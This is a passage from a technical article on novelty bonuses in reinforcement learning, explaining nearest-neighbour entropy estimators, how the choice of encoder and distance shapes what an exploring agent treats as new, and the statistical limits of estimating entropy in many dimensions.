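# How the choice of distance decides what a novelty-seeking agent treats as new

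## Turning a distance between states into a reward for novelty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a state, such as a camera image or the joint angles of a simulated robot. It picks an action, and a new state follows. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Usually, a designer also supplies a reward, such as the score in a video game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

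Learning from task rewards alone works badly when those rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), and an agent that presses buttons at random has almost nothing to learn from. One remedy is a novelty bonus, also known as an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching states unlike those it has recorded. Some researchers drop the task reward altogether for a first phase of training, so the agent explores using only the bonus and is given tasks later. What it explores then depends on how it measures the difference between states.

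### Spreading visits over the states

Any policy, run for long enough, produces a distribution of visited states: the share of time p(s) that the agent spends in each state s. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, asked what an agent should learn when it has no reward at all, and proposed that it look for the policy whose distribution of visits has the highest entropy. For a finite set of states the entropy is

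H(p) = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

and it is largest when every state gets the same share. With four states, equal visits give log 4 = 1.39 (logarithms here are natural). An agent that spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others scores 0.17.

The usual argument for this goal is that the agent does not yet know its task, so any state might matter and it should be able to reach all of them. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, add that a policy that visits states perfectly evenly minimises the worst-case regret over later tasks of reaching an unknown goal. They assume that every policy is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was. They acknowledge that this excludes dangerous states, so the assumption does not hold for a real robot that can fall down a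 staircase.

An agent can cover states evenly without learning about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a three-state example in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises state entropy skips that action, goes to a random state that carries no information about the fact, and stays there.

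Hazan and colleagues use a loop to turn the goal of maximizing entropy into an ordinary reward. The algorithm estimates the current distribution of visits and rewards each state by the slope of the entropy with respect to that state's share of visits, p(s). This slope is −log p(s) up to a constant, so rarely visited states get high rewards. A planner finds a policy that does well on this reward, the algorithm mixes that policy into the existing ones with a small weight, and the loop repeats. The researchers prove that the mixture comes within any chosen margin of the best attainable entropy. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, apply the same identity to state-action pairs, where an agent that receives −log p at each step has an average reward equal to the entropy of its visits to those pairs. They also point out that this is circular,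 since the reward depends on the visits, the visits on the policy, and the policy on the reward.

All of this requires p(s). In a small grid, the agent can estimate it by counting its visits to each state. When the states are joint angles or images, they vary so finely that the agent almost never meets exactly the same one twice, so nearly every count stays at one.

### Estimating entropy from nearest neighbours

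For continuous states the share p(s) gives way to a density f(x), the share of visits per unit of volume around the point x. The corresponding quantity is differential entropy:

H(f) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx.

If the visits are spread evenly over an interval of length L, their differential entropy is log L, which is 0.69 for length 2 and −0.69 for length ½. Unlike the entropy of a finite set, it can therefore be negative, and its value depends on the coordinates the designer uses for the states.

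Differential entropy is the average of −log f(x) over the visited states, where f is their density. This density is unknown, so the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator replaces it with an estimate based on distances between states. Kozachenko and Leonenko published the estimator in 1987, and the review *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy* (2024) credits them with the first entropy estimator of the nearest-neighbour type. Their version used only the nearest neighbour. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (Berrett, Samworth and Yuan, 2016) gives the general form for the k-th nearest.

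Take n visited states as points in a space of d dimensions. Around a point xᵢ, draw a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour, and write ρᵢ for the radius. This radius is the k-NN distance. The ball takes in k of the other n − 1 points, or a share of k/(n − 1). Its volume is Vρᵢᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (2 on a line, π in a plane). Density is share over volume, so

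f(xᵢ) ≈ k / [(n − 1) V ρᵢᵈ].

The balls are smaller in crowded regions than around isolated points, so the estimated density is higher in crowded regions. Averaging −log of the estimated density over all the points gives an estimate of the entropy.

Done naively, the average comes out too low. The true probability inside the ball varies from sample to sample, and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, work out the expected log-probability inside the ball exactly. It is ψ(k) − ψ(n), where ψ is the digamma function, a relative of the logarithm: ψ(1) = −0.577, and ψ(k) adds 1 + ½ + … + 1/(k − 1) to that. For large n, ψ(n) is nearly log(n − 1), so in practice the correction amounts to putting exp ψ(k) where k stood. The full estimator, as Berrett and colleagues give it, is

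Ĥ = (1/n) Σᵢ log[(n − 1) V ρᵢᵈ / exp ψ(k)].

The correction raises the estimate by 0.58 for k = 1 and by 0.18 for k = 3, and it shrinks as k grows. Kraskov and colleagues note that the derivation still makes one approximation, treating the density as constant inside each ball. This is harmless when the balls are tiny, but less so when there are few points in many dimensions. The theory also assumes that the points are drawn independently, whereas each of an agent's states depends on the one before.

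### From the estimator to the bonus

The logarithm splits the formula into pieces. Each point contributes

d log ρᵢ + log(n − 1) + log V − ψ(k),

and everything after the first term is the same for every state as long as n, k and d stay fixed. Terms that never vary cannot change which spread of visits scores best, so designers drop them, along with the multiplier d. What survives is log ρᵢ. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, write the full and the reduced versions as proportional to each other. That is a little loose (the relation is a positive multiple plus a constant), but the best-scoring arrangement of points is the same.

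The last step is less innocent. If a state coincides with its neighbour, ρᵢ is zero and log ρᵢ is minus infinity. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, add 1 inside the logarithm for numerical stability, and Seo and colleagues do the same. Their bonus for reaching state i is

log(1 + ρᵢ).

For long distances this behaves like log ρᵢ, but for short ones it is close to ρᵢ, so the total is no longer an estimate of entropy, even up to constants. In their survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) conclude that for most nearest-neighbour bonuses the connection to rigorous entropy estimation remains unclear. They name the work of Mutti and colleagues as one of the few with a provable link.

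For example, suppose four states are represented by the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and k = 1. Each of the first three is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour and gets a bonus of log(1 + 0.1) = 0.095. The state at 2.0 is 1.8 from its nearest neighbour and gets log(1 + 1.8) = 1.03, nearly eleven times as much. During training, an agent with this bonus will head for the region around 2.0.

Suppose the agent gets there and lands at 2.05. The points at 2.0 and 2.05 are now each other's nearest neighbours, so both earn log 1.05 ≈ 0.05, and the region has gone from the most rewarding to the least in one visit. A larger k makes novelty wear off more slowly. With k = 2, the reward depends on the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, so both points would still earn more than 1 and the region would stay attractive until a third visit.

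The exact form of the bonus varies between papers, which can matter a good deal. Liu and Abbeel average over all k neighbours and raise each distance to the power of the number of dimensions (15 in their agent) before adding the 1. Distances of 0.1 and 1.8 would then give bonuses of practically zero and 8.8. Aubret and colleagues omit the exponent when they reproduce this bonus.

### What the formula leaves open

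In the example, 2.0 might represent an undiscovered room or a flicker in the wallpaper, and the arithmetic is the same for both. The choice of encoder, metric and sample determines which one it represents.

The encoder is the function that turns a state into a vector, its embedding. The first agents to maximise a nearest-neighbour entropy estimate had essentially no encoder. Mutti and colleagues introduced that objective in 2021 with an algorithm called MEPOL, which measured distances directly between selected simulator variables. Their simulated four-legged "Ant" has 29 state variables, but they computed the entropy over only 7, which describe the position of the body and the orientation of the torso. They kept 24 of 47 variables for a humanoid and 24 of 63 for a robot hand. They say MEPOL could handle more, and support this with a test in 200 dimensions, but they chose the subsets to get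 reliable behaviour that people could interpret by eye. The Ant learned to jump, rotate and navigate, and the humanoid learned to crawl and stand up. But a person had decided beforehand that a new torso position would count as new and a new joint velocity would not.

Nobody can pick out variables by hand when the state is an image, so Liu and Abbeel's method, APT (Active Pre-Training), applies the same estimate in a space learned by a neural network encoder that trains alongside the agent. The training takes two randomly shifted and recoloured copies of one image and pulls their embeddings together relative to those of other images. Seo and colleagues' method, RE3, instead uses a neural network with random weights that are never trained. The distance between two states therefore stays fixed, whereas in APT it changes as the encoder learns. *Never Give Up*, an Atari-playing agent that Puigdomènech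 Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues described in a 2020 paper of the same name, trains its encoder to predict which action led from one image to the next. Features that the agent cannot influence don't help with that prediction, so the training does little to preserve them in the embedding.

The metric, the rule that assigns a distance to two embeddings, gets less attention. Nearly everyone uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance, though the estimator does not require it. Kraskov and colleagues use the largest difference along any coordinate and change the ball's volume to match. *Never Give Up* divides squared distances by a running average of the squared k-NN distance, because typical distances between embeddings differ from one game to another. It then converts closeness to the neighbours into an approximate number of past visits, and its bonus is one over the square root of that number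 rather than a logarithm.

The reward also depends on which states are in the sample, because the agent measures its distance only from those. Searching every state it has seen takes a lot of computation, as Laskin, Yarats and colleagues note in *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that explore without a task. The methods reduce this computation in different ways.

| Method | Source | Encoder | Where it looks for neighbours |
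|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | Mutti and colleagues | none; hand-picked simulator variables | the current batch of trajectories |
| *Never Give Up* | Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues | network that predicts actions | the current episode |
| APT | Liu and Abbeel | network that matches altered copies of an image | a random minibatch of past states |
| RE3 | Seo and colleagues | random network, never trained | the whole replay buffer (the stored record of past states) |
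| ProtoRL | Laskin and colleagues | network that sorts states into clusters | the cluster centres |

In the four-point example, if a minibatch leaves out 0.1, the nearest neighbour of 0 is at distance 0.2 and the bonus for 0 nearly doubles, to 0.18, although the agent's history is unchanged. If the agent also reached 2.05 in an earlier episode, the bonus for 2.0 is 0.05 when the search covers the whole buffer, but 1.03 when it covers only the current episode.

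The estimator is still in use. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated robots, with up to 50 policies running in parallel copies of one environment. A state's nearest neighbour may come from another policy's run, so each policy gets more reward by going where the others do not.

### A novelty bonus without a distance

The main alternative, random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda and colleagues, does not compare pairs of states. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each state into a vector, and a second network learns to reproduce that vector for the states the agent visits. The bonus is the second network's error, which tends to be small for states like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

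*Never Give Up* combines this error with nearest-neighbour distances. Its episodic memory starts each episode empty, so a state seen in thousands of earlier episodes earns the same episodic bonus as a new one if both are equally far from the states already visited in the current episode. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues multiply that bonus by a factor from RND, which they keep between 1 and 5. Familiarity from earlier episodes can therefore lower the factor to 1, but it cannot reduce the reward below the episodic bonus.

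## Mathematical proof: entropy changes when the space is stretched

An invertible encoder keeps every detail of a state, since the state can be recovered from its embedding, but it can still change what the agent looks for. It may move some states farther apart and others closer together, and the novelty bonus depends on those distances. An exact formula gives the effect on the true entropy, and any error from estimating entropy with a finite number of visits is additional.

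### The change-of-variables rule

Let a smooth, invertible encoder map each state x to an embedding z. Suppose the agent spends a share P of its time in a small region of volume v around x. The encoder maps this region to one of volume J(x)·v, where J(x) is the absolute value of the determinant of the encoder's matrix of partial derivatives (in one dimension, the absolute value of the slope). The share of time is still P, because the encoder doesn't change which visits occur. Density is share divided by volume, so if the density of visits at x is f(x), the density at z is f(x)/J(x).

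Taking −log of that gives −log f(x) + log J(x). Averaging over all visits,

H(embeddings) = H(states) + average of log J(x).

If the encoder stretches all lengths by the same factor a in d dimensions, it multiplies every volume by aᵈ. The last term then adds d log a to the entropy of every policy, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest entropy. If J varies from place to place, the last term depends on where the agent goes. An agent that maximises entropy in the embedding then behaves as if it were maximising the entropy of its states plus an unintended reward of log J(x) per visit.

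For example, suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the encoder keeps 0 to 0.9 unchanged but stretches 0.9 to 1 tenfold. The embedding is a line of length 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. An agent whose visits are uniform in the embedding spends 1/1.9, or 53%, of its time in the stretched tenth of the states.

| Visits | Share of time in [0.9, 1] | Entropy over states | Entropy over embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
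| even over the states | 10% | 0 | 0.23 |
| even over the embeddings | 53% | −0.57 | 0.64 |

Each agent has the highest possible entropy in its own column. Stretching multiplies nearest-neighbour distances in the last tenth by ten, which raises the bonus there by adding log 10 ≈ 2.3 to log ρ. This extra bonus disappears only once the agent's visits are ten times as dense in that region as elsewhere.

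More dimensions make this much worse. If the stretched region holds a tenth of the volume and the encoder stretches it tenfold in every direction, the region receives 92% of the visits in two dimensions and 99% in three. Even a 10% stretch in each of 50 dimensions multiplies the region's volume by 117 and raises its share of the visits from 10% to 93%. These figures assume that the agent can distribute its visits freely and that the embeddings fill all the dimensions, but real agents and encoders often satisfy neither condition.

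An encoder could in principle produce any ranking of states by novelty. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) studied programs that flag a data point as abnormal when its density is low, which is nearly the same test as a novelty bonus. They prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a continuous invertible map that gives every point a density equal to its score. The map changes only the last coordinate, stretching it at each point by the original density divided by the desired score.

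If that score is the same everywhere, the result is an even spread. So for almost any behaviour that visits every part of a convex state space, there are coordinates in which the visits are uniform and the agent is a perfect explorer.

Le Lan and Dinh also show that in two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution, and so its entropy, unchanged. Forcing the embeddings into a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, therefore does not help.

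These proofs show only that someone could deliberately build such a map, and Le Lan and Dinh grant that people rarely design input features to mislead. But unprocessed data can mislead too, because raw pixel values are also a choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which nearly all pixels were shades of black, about one in a thousand was white and one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey. A person notices the white pixels. A perfect density model flags only the grey ones, because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times more colour space than the white ones, which makes the two equally dense.

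### Evenness needs a reference measure

Relative entropy avoids the dependence on coordinates. Let r(x) be a reference density, meaning the spread of visits that the designer regards as even. The relative entropy of the visits is

D = ∫ f(x) log[f(x)/r(x)] dx.

The relative entropy between the density of the agent's visits, f, and a reference density, r, is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the agent should minimize it. An invertible encoder that stretches volume near x by a factor J(x) divides both densities by J(x). Their ratio therefore stays the same, and so does the best policy.

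This works only if the encoder maps the reference as well as the visits. In the example, a reference that is flat over the states has density 1 on the unstretched part of the embedding and 0.1 on the stretched part. With this reference, the best share of visits for the last tenth of the states is again 10%. An agent that maximises plain entropy in the embedding in effect uses a reference that is flat over the embedding instead, which raises the best share to 53%.

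The correction is easy to compute if r is known. *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* (2016) points out that an estimate of relative entropy follows directly from the nearest-neighbour estimate of H, since

D = −H(f) − ∫ f(x) log r(x) dx,

and the integral is just an average over the visits. (The paper prints the last term with a plus sign, but the definition requires a minus.) For the bonus, this means adding log r at each embedding, which takes 2.3 off every visit to the stretched part.

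Mathematics does not determine the reference r, though. For a robot arm, a reference that is uniform over joint angles is not uniform over hand positions, and neither is the true one. Nearest-neighbour bonuses choose a reference implicitly, because they convert distance into volume and treat equal volumes as equally worth visiting. Choosing a metric therefore means choosing which states are equally new. Le Lan and Dinh argue similarly that anomaly scores based on the ratio of two densities are unchanged by any invertible map, but that someone has to specify the background density.

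When an agent counts visits to cells instead of measuring distances, the cell boundaries determine what it treats as new. *Information Content Exploration* (2023) acknowledges that its score for a trajectory depends on how the designer divides up the state space. It proposes learning the division with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, and argues that relative entropy is unaffected as long as the learned code is invertible. But a code with finitely many values cannot be invertible on a continuous space, because it has to merge some states, which then count as one.

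Another option is temporal distance, the smallest number of steps between two states, which doesn't depend on how the states are represented. It can differ sharply from coordinate distance because, as Aubret and colleagues note, states with similar values aren't necessarily neighbours in the environment. For example, two spots on either side of a wall have similar coordinates but can be many steps apart.

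### Embeddings that do not fill their space

So far, the embeddings have had as many independent directions as coordinates. But a network may well output 50 numbers to represent a robot's position on a floor, which has only two coordinates. The embeddings then lie on a curved two-dimensional surface in 50-dimensional space. This surface has no volume in that space, so the embeddings have no density in the ordinary sense.

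The nearest-neighbour estimator still works if its formula uses the dimension of the surface, m, instead of the number of coordinates. *Estimation of Shannon differential entropy* credits Nilsson and Kleijn with such an estimator in 2004. Penrose and Yukich (2011) proved in *Limit theory for point processes in manifolds* that the estimate converges to the entropy per unit of surface volume. Their proof covers independent points drawn from a bounded region of the surface with a bounded density, and uses straight-line distances between nearest neighbours. The encoder still determines how much surface each group of states occupies, so stretching the surface still changes the entropy.

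Using the number of coordinates, d, instead of the surface's dimension, m, makes the entropy estimate wrong, but the bonus can still rank policies correctly. On the surface, log ρ is roughly −(1/m) log(n f), plus a constant, so as n grows, the d log ρ term in the formula falls faster than the log n term rises. With d = 50 and m = 2, doubling the number of visits lowers the entropy estimate by about 17, even if the agent's behaviour is the same. For a fixed number of visits, however, the average of log ρ is still the surface entropy divided by m, plus a constant, so it ranks policies correctly. Seo and colleagues' simplification of the full estimator to a sum of log distances is therefore sound when every state has the same intrinsic dimension.

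The novelty bonus can depend on the dimension of the embeddings. Suppose the embeddings of a corridor form a line of length 1, while those of a room some distance away fill a square with sides of length 1. If an agent makes 5,000 evenly spread visits to each, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.0001 in the corridor and 0.008 in the room, 80 times as far, because adding points shrinks the gaps faster on a line than in a square. An agent with a log-distance bonus therefore gets a larger bonus by leaving the corridor. For k = 1, the split with the highest expected total bonus gives the corridor about 0.4% of 10,000 visits, and 0.04% of a million.

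The sum has no true entropy to estimate here, because corridor visits have a density per metre and room visits have a density per square metre. A designer would need to decide how many metres of corridor count as one square metre of room. The theory in *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) excludes such cases by definition, because it says a space has dimension D only if the reference measure gives every small ball of radius r the same volume, a constant times rᴰ.

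### The "+1" and the scale of the embedding

With a pure log ρ bonus, multiplying every embedding by ten adds 2.3 to the bonus of every state and leaves the differences between states alone. Adding 1 inside the logarithm breaks this. Take the four states from the earlier example, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 with k = 1, and rescale them:

| Embeddings multiplied by | Bonus for each clustered state | Bonus for the isolated state | Difference |
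|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.94 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 5.20 | 2.80 |

Under pure log ρ the difference would be 2.89 in every row. Instead, multiplying by ten more than doubles the difference, while the isolated state's bonus falls from eleven times that of the others to about four times. Rescaling a network's output therefore changes the balance between the bonus and any task reward combined with it. If the encoder is still training, the scale of its output may also drift without deliberate rescaling.

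At small scales, the bonus can also lose its preference for even coverage. Liu and Abbeel's version, log(1 + ρᵈ), is nearly ρᵈ when distances are short. Penrose and Yukich prove that the sum of ρᵐ over all the points, times the volume of a unit ball, converges to the volume of the region the points occupy, where m is the region's dimension. The limit doesn't depend on how the points are distributed within the region, provided that their density has positive upper and lower bounds. So when the embeddings fill all d dimensions and distances are short, this bonus rewards the volume of the region they occupy and almost nothing else.

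If an agent on a line makes 90% of its visits to one half and 10% to the other, its entropy is 0.37 lower than if it spread its visits evenly. When evenly spread visits would be 0.001 apart, the agent's average log(1 + ρ) is only about 0.1% lower than for an even spread, so the agent has very little to learn from.

Seo and colleagues use log(1 + ρ) without the power. This works better because, in two or more dimensions, the average distance is still largest for an even spread, again by a result of Penrose and Yukich. *Never Give Up* divides distances by their running average, which removes a scale factor common to all embeddings but not a stretch that affects only some of them.

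### A theorem about rewards that ignore representation

In *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026) look for intrinsic rewards that depend on an agent's information and not on how it represents that information. They consider rewards that are a function of p(s), the density of the agent's long-run visits. They require that merging states into a coarser description never lowers the agent's total reward, and leaves it unchanged exactly when no information is lost. They prove that only strictly concave functions of 1/p(s), whose graphs always bend downward, meet this requirement.

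The logarithm is one such function and gives maximum-entropy exploration. The square root is another and gives the classic bonus of one over the square root of the visit count. Both belong to a family with one parameter, α, and within that family the authors derive an orderly trade-off between exploring and collecting task reward.

To see how the proof works, suppose two states each have volume 1, and the agent spends 90% of its time in one and 10% in the other. If the reward is log(1/p), its average is 0.9 log(1/0.9) + 0.1 log(1/0.1) = 0.33. Merging the states gives one state with volume 2 and all the visits, so 1/p is 2 and the reward is log 2 = 0.69. The average of the old values of 1/p, weighted by visits, is also 2. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a strictly concave function at an average is greater than the average of its values, unless the inputs are all equal. Merging therefore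 raises the average reward unless the states were equally dense.

The inequality holds only if the merged state keeps a volume of 2. If the designer counts it as one state of volume 1, the reward falls to log 1 = 0 and the inequality fails. Nedergaard and Morales Araya define p(s) as a density with respect to a chosen reference measure V, and their proof transforms V along with the states whenever the description changes. In the stretched-line example, if the encoder transforms V along with the states, the theorem guarantees that the reward is unchanged, and the agent spends 10% of its time in the last tenth. But an agent that calculates density from distances between embeddings uses ordinary volume in the embedding space, and goes back to spending 53% of its time there.

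So the theorem narrows the form of the reward, but the choice of representation remains, now as the choice of V. The paper largely acknowledges this. It recommends nearest-neighbour estimates for continuous states, says that estimating density in a transformed or smaller space is often preferable, and leaves the choice of that space to future research. Its conclusion that such rewards are independent of any particular representation is true only for a fixed V.

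They also defend the "+1" as justified by the theory, not merely a numerical trick, because log(1 + x) is strictly concave. Strict concavity does make an even spread score highest at every scale, but it puts no lower limit on the size of the advantage, which can be negligible at small scales.

### Measuring entropy before or after a transformation

A controlled experiment on a different kind of entropy shows how much the log J term can matter in training. Many learning algorithms, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), add a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions. For bounded actions, such as muscle commands between 0 and 1, PPO often draws an unbounded number u from a bell curve and then squashes it into the allowed range. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared policies that received the entropy bonus for u, for the squashed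 action a, or not at all.

The entropy of a equals the entropy of u plus the average of log J for the squashing function. The entropy of u depends only on the width of the bell curve, so a bonus on it favours a wider curve without affecting the centre. The squashing function is flattest near the limits, where it maps a wide range of u to a narrow range of actions, so J is tiny and log J is very negative. A bonus on the entropy of a therefore pulls the centre of the bell curve back towards the middle of the range.

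The researchers trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, and a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions to stand. They did three training runs for each condition and recorded how many actions fell within 5% of a limit.

| Entropy bonus on | Legs: actions near a limit | Legs: average return | Dog: actions near a limit | Dog: average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, before squashing | 71% | 13,829 | 46% | 471 |
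| nothing | 30% | 16,011 | 24% | 464 |
| a, after squashing | 19% | 15,539 | 5% | 594 |

The order of the three conditions was the same in every run for both tasks. He and colleagues also measured the gradients directly and found the inward pull that the formula predicts. They then scored each dog policy on the states the others had visited, to check that the policies did not differ only because they had reached different states. The centres of the bell curves kept the same order in all 18 comparisons.

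Neither choice of coordinates gave the best task performance in every case. The walking legs did best with no entropy bonus, and three runs per condition are too few to draw firm conclusions from the dog's returns. A simple penalty on the centre of the bell curve also kept the dog's actions away from the limits, so this effect doesn't require measuring entropy after squashing. The study concerns the entropy of actions, which PPO can calculate or estimate from samples without nearest neighbours. But it does isolate the coordinate term, which moved about half of all the legs' actions away from the limits.

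### Maximum entropy without learning

Agreeing on a reference measure would not help in the three-state example from Viteri and colleagues, where maximising entropy means skipping the one informative action. The entropy is a sum over three states, with no coordinates to distort. The agent begins in a start state without knowing which of two worlds it is in. The action TEST leads to state 0 in one world and state 1 in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. After either action, the agent stays permanently in the state it reached.

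The researchers score a policy by the entropy of its visits within a given world, averaged over possible runs, with later steps counting for less. The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the start state receives a tenth of the total weight. TEST puts the other nine tenths on a single state, for an entropy of 0.33, while RANDOM splits them equally between two states, for an entropy of 0.95. The more often a policy chooses TEST, the lower it scores, so every maximiser avoids it. Nobody can then guess from the resulting history what TEST would have shown with better than 50% accuracy.

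Even if the score pooled the visits from both worlds, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in, TEST would only tie. When the worlds are equally likely, TEST also leads to each of the two states half of the time, so the agent would have no reason to prefer it.

Count-based bonuses can fail in a similar way. In another environment that Viteri and colleagues describe, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring, and a display that shows random colours along with digits that respond to button presses. At startup the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display, or it can skip the inspection and keep the display. The display follows a known rule, so the agent learns nothing by watching it. Under a bonus that shrinks each time the same observation recurs, every optimal policy for a run of 64 steps or more skips the inspection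 and watches the display.

Expected information gain is the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. An agent rewarded for it inspects the machine whenever later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The agent needs a list of possible worlds and a probability for each to compute this reward, but not to compute a distance-based bonus. All of these results describe policies that maximise their objective exactly, in environments the researchers built to separate novelty from information. During training, an agent may restart many times and pick up the missing information, even if its final policy never looks for it.

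## Statistical theory: how well novelty can be estimated in many dimensions

The proofs about stretching used the true entropy, which assumes the agent knows the density of its visits. A real agent has to estimate entropy from a finite list of visited states. The bias of an estimator is its average error if the sampling were repeated many times, and its variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter around their own average. For the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator, variance stays small in any dimension, but bias becomes the main source of error as dimensions are added.

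### Where the bias comes from

The estimator treats the density as constant inside each state's k-NN ball, which *Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (2023) calls the local uniformity assumption. Jiao, Gao and Han (2017), in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal*, show what happens when it fails. Apart from a remainder of order 1/n, the bias is the average of

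log[f(x) / f̄(x)],

where f(x) is the density at the state and f̄(x) is the average density over its ball. At a peak of the density, the ball takes in thinner surroundings, so f̄ is too low and the state looks more novel than it is. In a gap between two crowded regions, the ball takes in some of the crowd and the state looks less novel than it is. Both errors shrink the apparent difference between common and rare states.

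The error depends on the radius of the ball. The ball has to hold about k/n of the visits in any number of dimensions, and in many dimensions it needs a large radius to do so. The table gives the radius at which a ball holds one other visit on average when 10,000 visits are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1.

| Dimensions | Radius | Share of balls that lie wholly inside the cube |
|---|---|---|
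| 2 | 0.006 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.0002% |

In ten dimensions, a state's neighbourhood extends more than a third of the way across the cube. A hundred times as much data would reduce its radius only to 0.23.

If we assume only that the density has a limited slope, f̄ can differ from f by an amount proportional to the radius. If the density has two derivatives, the effect of the slope cancels out, because the excess on one side of the ball offsets the shortage on the other. The remaining bias comes from curvature and is proportional to the radius squared. Since the radius shrinks like (k/n)^(1/d), this bias shrinks like (k/n)^(2/d).

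The last column of the table points to a second source of bias. A ball that crosses the edge of the reachable region contains space where no visit can fall. The formula includes this space, so the density estimate is too low and the entropy estimate too high. The effect is very small in one dimension. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, Berrett and colleagues calculate that it is exactly k(log 4 − 1)/n, or about 0.0001 for k = 3 and n = 10,000 points. Singh and Póczos, in *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation*, point out that the estimator doesn't correct for edges and that an earlier published proof overlooked this. Their bounds require the density to fall to zero at the edge.

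The effect on a single state's bonus can be much larger. If a small ball is centred on a corner of a d-dimensional cube, only 1/2^d of its volume lies inside the cube. For that part to hold the usual share of visits, the ball needs 2^d times the volume, and so twice the radius. A state in a corner, such as a robot arm with every joint at its limit, is therefore about twice as far from its nearest neighbour as an equally common state in the middle. In ten dimensions, a state in the middle would have to be 1,024 times rarer to be that far from its nearest neighbour.

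### What the theorems guarantee

The weakest guarantee is consistency, meaning that the error goes to zero as the sample grows. Devroye and Györfi (2021), in *On the consistency of the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimate*, show that for k = 1, given independent samples and a finite true entropy, the expected error goes to zero if and only if the average of log(‖x‖ + 1) is finite. Here ‖x‖ is the distance of a sample from the origin. The density need not be smooth. An encoder whose outputs stay within fixed limits meets the condition.

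They also give an example where the estimator fails. The density is uniform on a set of intervals with a total length of 1, so its entropy is 0. But the intervals start at 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. As the sample grows, the estimate goes to infinity.

In *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator*, Delattre and Fournier derive how fast the estimator's error shrinks for k = 1, which consistency alone does not establish. They assume independent samples, a smooth density and tails that are not too heavy, and they write the bias as a series in n^(−2/d), n^(−4/d) and so on. The variance is of order 1/n, so the random part of the error is of order n^(−1/2). In one, two or three dimensions, the bias shrinks faster than the random part and becomes negligible beside it in a large enough sample. In four dimensions the two shrink at the same rate, and in five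 or more the bias dominates.

Berrett and colleagues find the same limit in a different way. They call an estimator efficient if, for large samples, its squared error is as small as it would be if we knew the density f and averaged −log f over the sample. The ordinary estimator is typically efficient only in three or fewer dimensions, and only if k grows with the sample size.

Keeping k fixed, as exploring agents do, adds variance. The calculated increase in ten dimensions is 2.85/n for k = 1 and 0.40/n for k = 5, whatever the density. For a ten-dimensional bell curve, the unavoidable variance is 5/n, so k = 1 adds 57% and k = 5 adds 8%. Even with k = 1, the random error from 10,000 samples is typically only about 0.03.

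Both papers propose ways to remove the bias. Delattre and Fournier split the sample into parts of different sizes and combine the estimates so that the leading bias terms cancel. This multiplies the variance by about 35 in four dimensions and 109 in seven, and they doubt it is worthwhile unless the sample is very large.

Berrett and colleagues use the whole sample but combine the estimates for several values of k. The leading bias grows with k in a known way, so a weighted average with some negative weights can cancel it. They prove that this average is efficient in any number of dimensions if the density is smooth enough. The required smoothness rises with dimension, and in 50 dimensions the density needs roughly 25 derivatives or more.

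The proof also concerns the limit of ever larger samples. One value of k that satisfies its conditions is the sixth power of log n, which is larger than n until n reaches about 24 million. None of the novelty bonuses described earlier uses weights of this kind.

### The best that any estimator could do

Perhaps a better estimator would avoid the problem. The minimax rate limits how far that hope can go, because it is the fastest rate at which any estimator's worst-case error can shrink as the sample grows. Han, Jiao and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal rates of entropy estimation over Lipschitz balls*, found this rate for densities on a unit cube that fall smoothly to zero at the edge and may come arbitrarily close to zero inside it. For Lipschitz densities, which have a limited slope in a suitable average sense, the rate in two or more dimensions is

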